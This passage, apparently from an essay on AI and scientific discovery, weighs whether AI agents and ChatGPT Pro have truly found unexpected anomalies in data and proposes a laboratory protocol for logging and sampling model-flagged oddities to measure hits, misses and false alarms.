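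The agents that found the repeat pattern were in a situation closer to that of 1938, because they had to pick it out from an enormous number of sequences. But critics pointed to earlier research, so the agents may not have been the first to find it. In Panchekha's experiment, ChatGPT Pro identified a real variation in the planetary data that he had not mentioned. But the experiment was a single run on simulated data, and astronomers had known about the effect for centuries.

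None of these is a case in which a system doing an ordinary job reported, unprompted, an observation that contradicted accepted theory and that later experiments confirmed. AI companies publicise their successes, so a clear case would probably be famous by now, but few people have looked for one systematically. A laboratory could have a model check its raw data for routine mistakes and keep a dated log of everything the model flagged as strange. Staff could then follow up a random sample of those reports, along with a sample of the data the model passed as normal, to estimate how many real anomalies it caught, how many it missed and how many false alarms it raised.
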